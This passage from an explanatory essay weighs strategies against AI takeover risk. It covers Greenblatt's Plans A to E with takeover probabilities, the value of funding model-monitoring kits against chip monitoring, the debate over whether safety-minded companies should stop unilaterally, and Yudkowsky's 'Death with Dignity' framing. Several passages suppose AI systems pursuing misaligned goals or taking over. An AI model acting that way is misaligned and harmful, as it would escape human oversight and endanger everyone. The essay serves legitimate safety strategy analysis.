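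China has publicly supported international cooperation on AI. In mid-2026 its top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. Such a body could one day run inspections, but supporting it doesn't commit China to letting American auditors into its data centres.

At the start of December 2026, none of these positions committed either country to a joint limit on training. A trial in which each country let the other inspect one data centre would be much better evidence of willingness than another statement in favour of cooperation. It would put few secrets at risk if the inspectors only counted chips, and it would show whether officials could agree on basic terms such as who may enter the building.

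## Choosing where to put effort when success is uncertain

Neither the United States nor China has committed to a pause, so anyone deciding what to fund now must do so without knowing whether there will be one. Some measures are useful only in certain futures. Chip-monitoring equipment is valuable if the two countries sign a treaty and nearly worthless if they don't. A cheap way for a few employees to monitor their company's models is most useful if there is no treaty and the company is in a hurry.

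To compare such measures, a funder can list the possible futures, estimate how likely each one is, and estimate how many percentage points of risk the measure would remove there. A measure may also add risk in some futures, which has to be subtracted:

value of a measure = Σ P(future *i*) × (risk removed in *i* − risk added in *i*)

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. Greater political will allows more time for safety work before developers build the most dangerous systems. Under most of the plans, people eventually hand the remaining safety work to AI systems they hope are trustworthy enough to do it.

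| Plan | Conditions | Risk of AI takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work and slow, controlled development | 7% | 5%* |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work | 15%* | 10%* |
| C | A leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily | 30%* | 25%* |
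| D | A small team inside the company has limited compute and little support from its leaders | 45% | 40%* |
| E | Almost nobody is working on the problem | 75% | 20%* |

The numbers with asterisks are illustrative, and the other three are Greenblatt's. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* reports his 45% for Plan D and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

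Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says he was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. That record is a reason to take his estimate seriously, although nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. Christiano's estimate is in the same range. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be around 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

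Greenblatt has also become less optimistic about cooperation. In his work on AI 2040, he now estimates the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D.

AI 2040 labels its plans differently from the 2025 plans, adding a Plan S and using "Plan A" for the specific US–China deal described earlier. Scott Alexander uses broader categories, with "Plan A" covering any attempt at a global pause and "Plan C" covering everything else. A claim that "Plan C" would probably work can therefore mean quite different things depending on who makes it.

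### A worked example

With the probabilities in the table, the overall risk of takeover is

5% × 7% + 10% × 15% + 25% × 30% + 40% × 45% + 20% × 75% ≈ 42%.

Plans D and E account for 33 of those 42 percentage points, and Plan A for less than half a point. Suppose a funder can pay for either chip-monitoring equipment or a free kit of methods for monitoring models inside a company. The funder guesses that they would remove this many percentage points of risk in each future:

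| Future | Probability | Chip monitoring | Monitoring kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 3 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| E | 20% | 0 | −2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **2.05** |

The kit achieves nothing in Plan A because developers there would already have better methods. It does harm in Plan E because a careless company uses it as an excuse to let its agents run unsupervised for longer. Overall, the kit is still about eight times as valuable as the chip monitoring. If the other futures keep their relative likelihoods, chip monitoring is the better choice only if Plan A is at least 41% likely, so the funder needs to judge whether Plan A's probability is above or below 41% but doesn't need a precise estimate.

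In this example, the kit reduces overall risk more than chip monitoring does, because Plan D is eight times as likely as Plan A and has much more risk to remove. Comparing relative reductions would have given the wrong answer, since chip monitoring removes 43% of the risk in Plan A and the kit removes only 9% of the risk in Plan D.

Greenblatt advises putting most effort into Plans C and D, and stresses the importance of the people who work in and run AI companies. That advice makes sense if those futures are likely and a small team could still make a large difference in them.

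Putting all effort into preparing for one future is risky, though. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for plans that still work when some of their parts fail. It gives the example of Google, which tries both to keep its models from pursuing misaligned goals and to limit the harm if they do.

### Changing which future arrives

So far the probability of each future has been fixed, but advocacy tries to change it. The value of advocacy is the probability it moves from one future to another, multiplied by the difference in risk between them. Moving one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points, or by 0.26 points under Greenblatt's newer estimate. To match the monitoring kit, a campaign would have to move between five and eight points, which would at least double the chance of Plan A.

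Less ambitious campaigns can be worth as much. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 0.30 points, which is more than the newer figure for moving it from D to A. Persuading a careless company to hire ten safety researchers and listen to them might be easier than persuading two governments to sign a treaty.

*The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues that the field neglects advocacy. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk, and declares this conflict of interest. According to the essay, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and should have at least as many advocates as researchers. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who thinks companies could remove much of the problem by doing about 40 known things, none of which seem that hard, but has become much more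 pessimistic about how many they will find the time or appetite to do.

The essay's evidence that advocacy works is mixed. Forty members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but AI advanced so much meanwhile that many might have spoken up anyway. Persuasion is also slow. In Broockman and Kalla's study of political canvassing, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. That is plausible, but it means persuading each policymaker takes more effort.

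Advocacy can backfire too. The essay cites Richard Ngo's argument that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to race or to start new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. On Greenblatt's original numbers, a campaign would do more harm than good if, for every point of probability it moved from Plan D to Plan A, it moved more than about 1.3 points from Plan D to Plan E. With his newer estimate for Plan A, that threshold drops to about 0.9 points.

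### Whether a careful company should stop alone

In autumn 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued about whether the most safety-minded companies should stop without waiting for anyone else. Alexander opposed a unilateral stop in his essay "Against SURA". SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals keep racing, and that their employees should resign, including those who work on alignment.

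Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He expects that in many of the futures where humanity survives, careful people inside AI companies will have used imperfect methods to keep AI under control until it could help with the rest of the problem. If those people leave, these futures become more dangerous.

Decker's earlier point about rivals catching up, from the essay Mechanize sponsored, also counts against stopping alone. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the pressure on each company, since every week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

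But Decker's argument depends on which company stops. In the race model discussed earlier, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If the leader drops out, the next two companies may be nearly tied, leaving the new leader little room to be careful. The original leader would have more room if the second-place company dropped out instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts that people should prepare for a future without a pause, and that extreme versions of SURA could make that future worse. But he thinks Alexander treats a few resignations as though every careful person would leave at once. In his view, people who quit while raising the alarm clearly help the case for a pause, and a reasonable number of such resignations would probably help even without one.

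The weighting method shows what they disagree about. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global deal, the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a deal, and it is 40% if the race continues with the careful company in it. The overall risk is then 37%. If the company stops, the chance of a deal has to reach a certain level for the overall risk to fall:

| Risk if the race continues without the company | Chance of a deal needed |
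|---|---|
| 38% | 4% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 41% | 13% |
| 45% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |

If the company's presence makes no difference to the risk, stopping is worthwhile as long as it makes a deal even slightly more likely. If the company has been making the race more dangerous by speeding it up, as in the top row, stopping could lower the risk even if it made a deal less likely. But if the company makes the race much safer, stopping is worthwhile only if it makes a deal much more likely.

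People's views on alignment also affect the answer. Alexander thinks a plan without a pause has at least a 90% chance of working if it is carried out very well. He puts the overall probability of doom at 25%, slightly above the 20% reported earlier for extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, finds it wild to think that one company could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is unsure. He thinks the companies might carry out a workable plan badly, and that even if people solve alignment, they might still lose control of the future because they have no good plan for using the resulting AI.

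Stopping is easier to justify for someone who is more pessimistic about a continuing race. Suppose the risk in such a race is 95% if the careful company takes part and 96% if it stops. Stopping then lowers the overall risk if it raises the chance of a deal from 10% to just over 11%. In the 41% row, where the company's participation also changes the risk by one point, the chance of a deal has to reach 13%. Someone who expects near-certain failure without a pause should therefore find SURA more attractive than Alexander does, even if they agree about everything else.

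#### What an employee should do

The same reasoning applies to one person's resignation. Suppose an alignment researcher's staying lowers the risk in a continuing race by 0.01 percentage points. With the figures above, quitting does more good only if it raises the chance of a deal by more than about 0.03 percentage points. A famous scientist who resigns and testifies to Congress might raise it that much, but someone who leaves quietly almost certainly wouldn't. If the company would hire an equally good replacement, however, the researcher's leaving would raise the risk very little.

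An engineer who makes the models more capable is in a different position, because staying may add to the risk. The demand that everybody resign regardless of their job is therefore hard to defend by its consequences alone. Employees can also act without quitting. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* suggests signing public statements and objecting on the record when a company weakens a safety pledge.

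AI companies can also promise to stop if every other company does. In March 2026, the group StopTheRace.ai planned a protest asking them to make this promise. *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment. It called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. A company that made the promise would keep competing until all the others agreed, so it would lose very little if they never did. Even a small chance of success could therefore justify making the promise.

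#### The moral objection

Some people would refuse to help build a dangerous AI even if they were sure that refusing made things worse. They think it is wrong to take part in something that could kill everyone, just as many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two. Philosophers call a view deontological if it forbids some actions for reasons other than their consequences. Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but he thinks that racing to superintelligence under present conditions is wrong by that standard. He accepts that a person might decide to do it anyway, provided they don't pretend otherwise. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it if they didn't.

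No estimate of risk can answer this objection, because the objection rules out some options regardless of the estimate. But it needs a limit. Alexander compares working at an AI company to using its products, since customers' money also pays for the next model. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling, because one subscriber contributes almost nothing and isn't trying to build anything. Employees and customers do differ, but some cases between them are hard to judge, such as an investor or a researcher whose safety method makes a model easier to sell.

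People on both sides can test whether their disagreement is moral by asking whether they would change their minds if staying clearly lowered the risk. If they would, they disagree about probabilities, and evidence from resignations and safety research could help settle that.

### Whether low odds make effort pointless

Yudkowsky addressed why a pessimist should still bother with safety work in an April 2022 essay, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would still leave it close to zero. He suggested that people try to raise the log-odds of survival, which he called "dignity", instead of measuring success by whether humanity survives.

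If the chance of survival is *s*, the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*). Doubling the odds adds one bit, so raising the chance from *s*₀ to *s*₁ adds

log₂[*s*₁/(1 − *s*₁)] − log₂[*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)] bits.

For a world of eight billion people, that gives:

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in bits | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 1.00 | 80,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 1.01 | 80 million |
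| 50% to 51% | 0.06 | 80 million |
| 50% to 67% | 1.00 | 1.3 billion |

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds about 18 times as many bits of log-odds as raising it from 50% to 51%, but both save the same number of people in expectation because both add one percentage point. Someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation should therefore judge a project by the percentage points it adds, whatever the starting chance. So safety work can be worth funding even if Yampolskiy's estimates are right.

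Low odds matter if they make each percentage point harder to gain. Suppose a year of good work always doubles the odds of survival. That adds about one percentage point if the chance of survival starts at 1%, but about 17 points if it starts at 50%. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that he has since allowed himself to try a little less hard.

If someone thinks those two worlds are equally likely, about 94% of the value of that year's work comes from the world where the chance of survival starts at 50%. They therefore have good reason to choose work that suits this more hopeful world, even though they may well be living in the other one.

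Yudkowsky warns against a careless version of this reasoning, in which people assume whatever would make their plan work because they would be doomed otherwise. He says a person could justify at most one such bet, if any. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with less than a 3% chance of existing. They may also overlook the harm the plan would do if any of the assumptions is false. People on both sides of the argument about stopping alone could make this mistake, by assuming that a treaty will follow or that alignment will be easy.

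#### Does the essay counsel despair?

In his essay on "dying with dignity", Yudkowsky asks whether the phrase means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. He answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve the odds. He also wants people to be ready to use any unexpected good news. He opposes lying and other unethical schemes, which he expects would fail and would make it harder for people to trust each other when it mattered. The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, but most of it seems to have been serious.

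*MIRI’s death with dignity but in 80 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's essay as a way to stay motivated. People who believe that nothing they do will make survival likely tend to stop trying. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or adopt a more hopeful belief, which may be false. Yudkowsky instead proposes changing the goal to something they can still achieve.

The name may defeat that purpose. Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agrees with the strategy but finds the phrase depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their own lives. A leading alignment researcher also told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that an argument for continuing to work can discourage the people it is meant to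 help.

Ladish prefers the phrase "play to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly, and the player acts as though one of them will come. A reader commenting on his essay objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways in which AI could turn out well, so someone who believes they have found the only out might do something drastic and ruin several others they hadn't noticed. Ladish replied that he worries more about people who never try to make a good plan than about people who make dangerous ones. The reader pointed out that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so even a few dangerous plans could outweigh many good ones.
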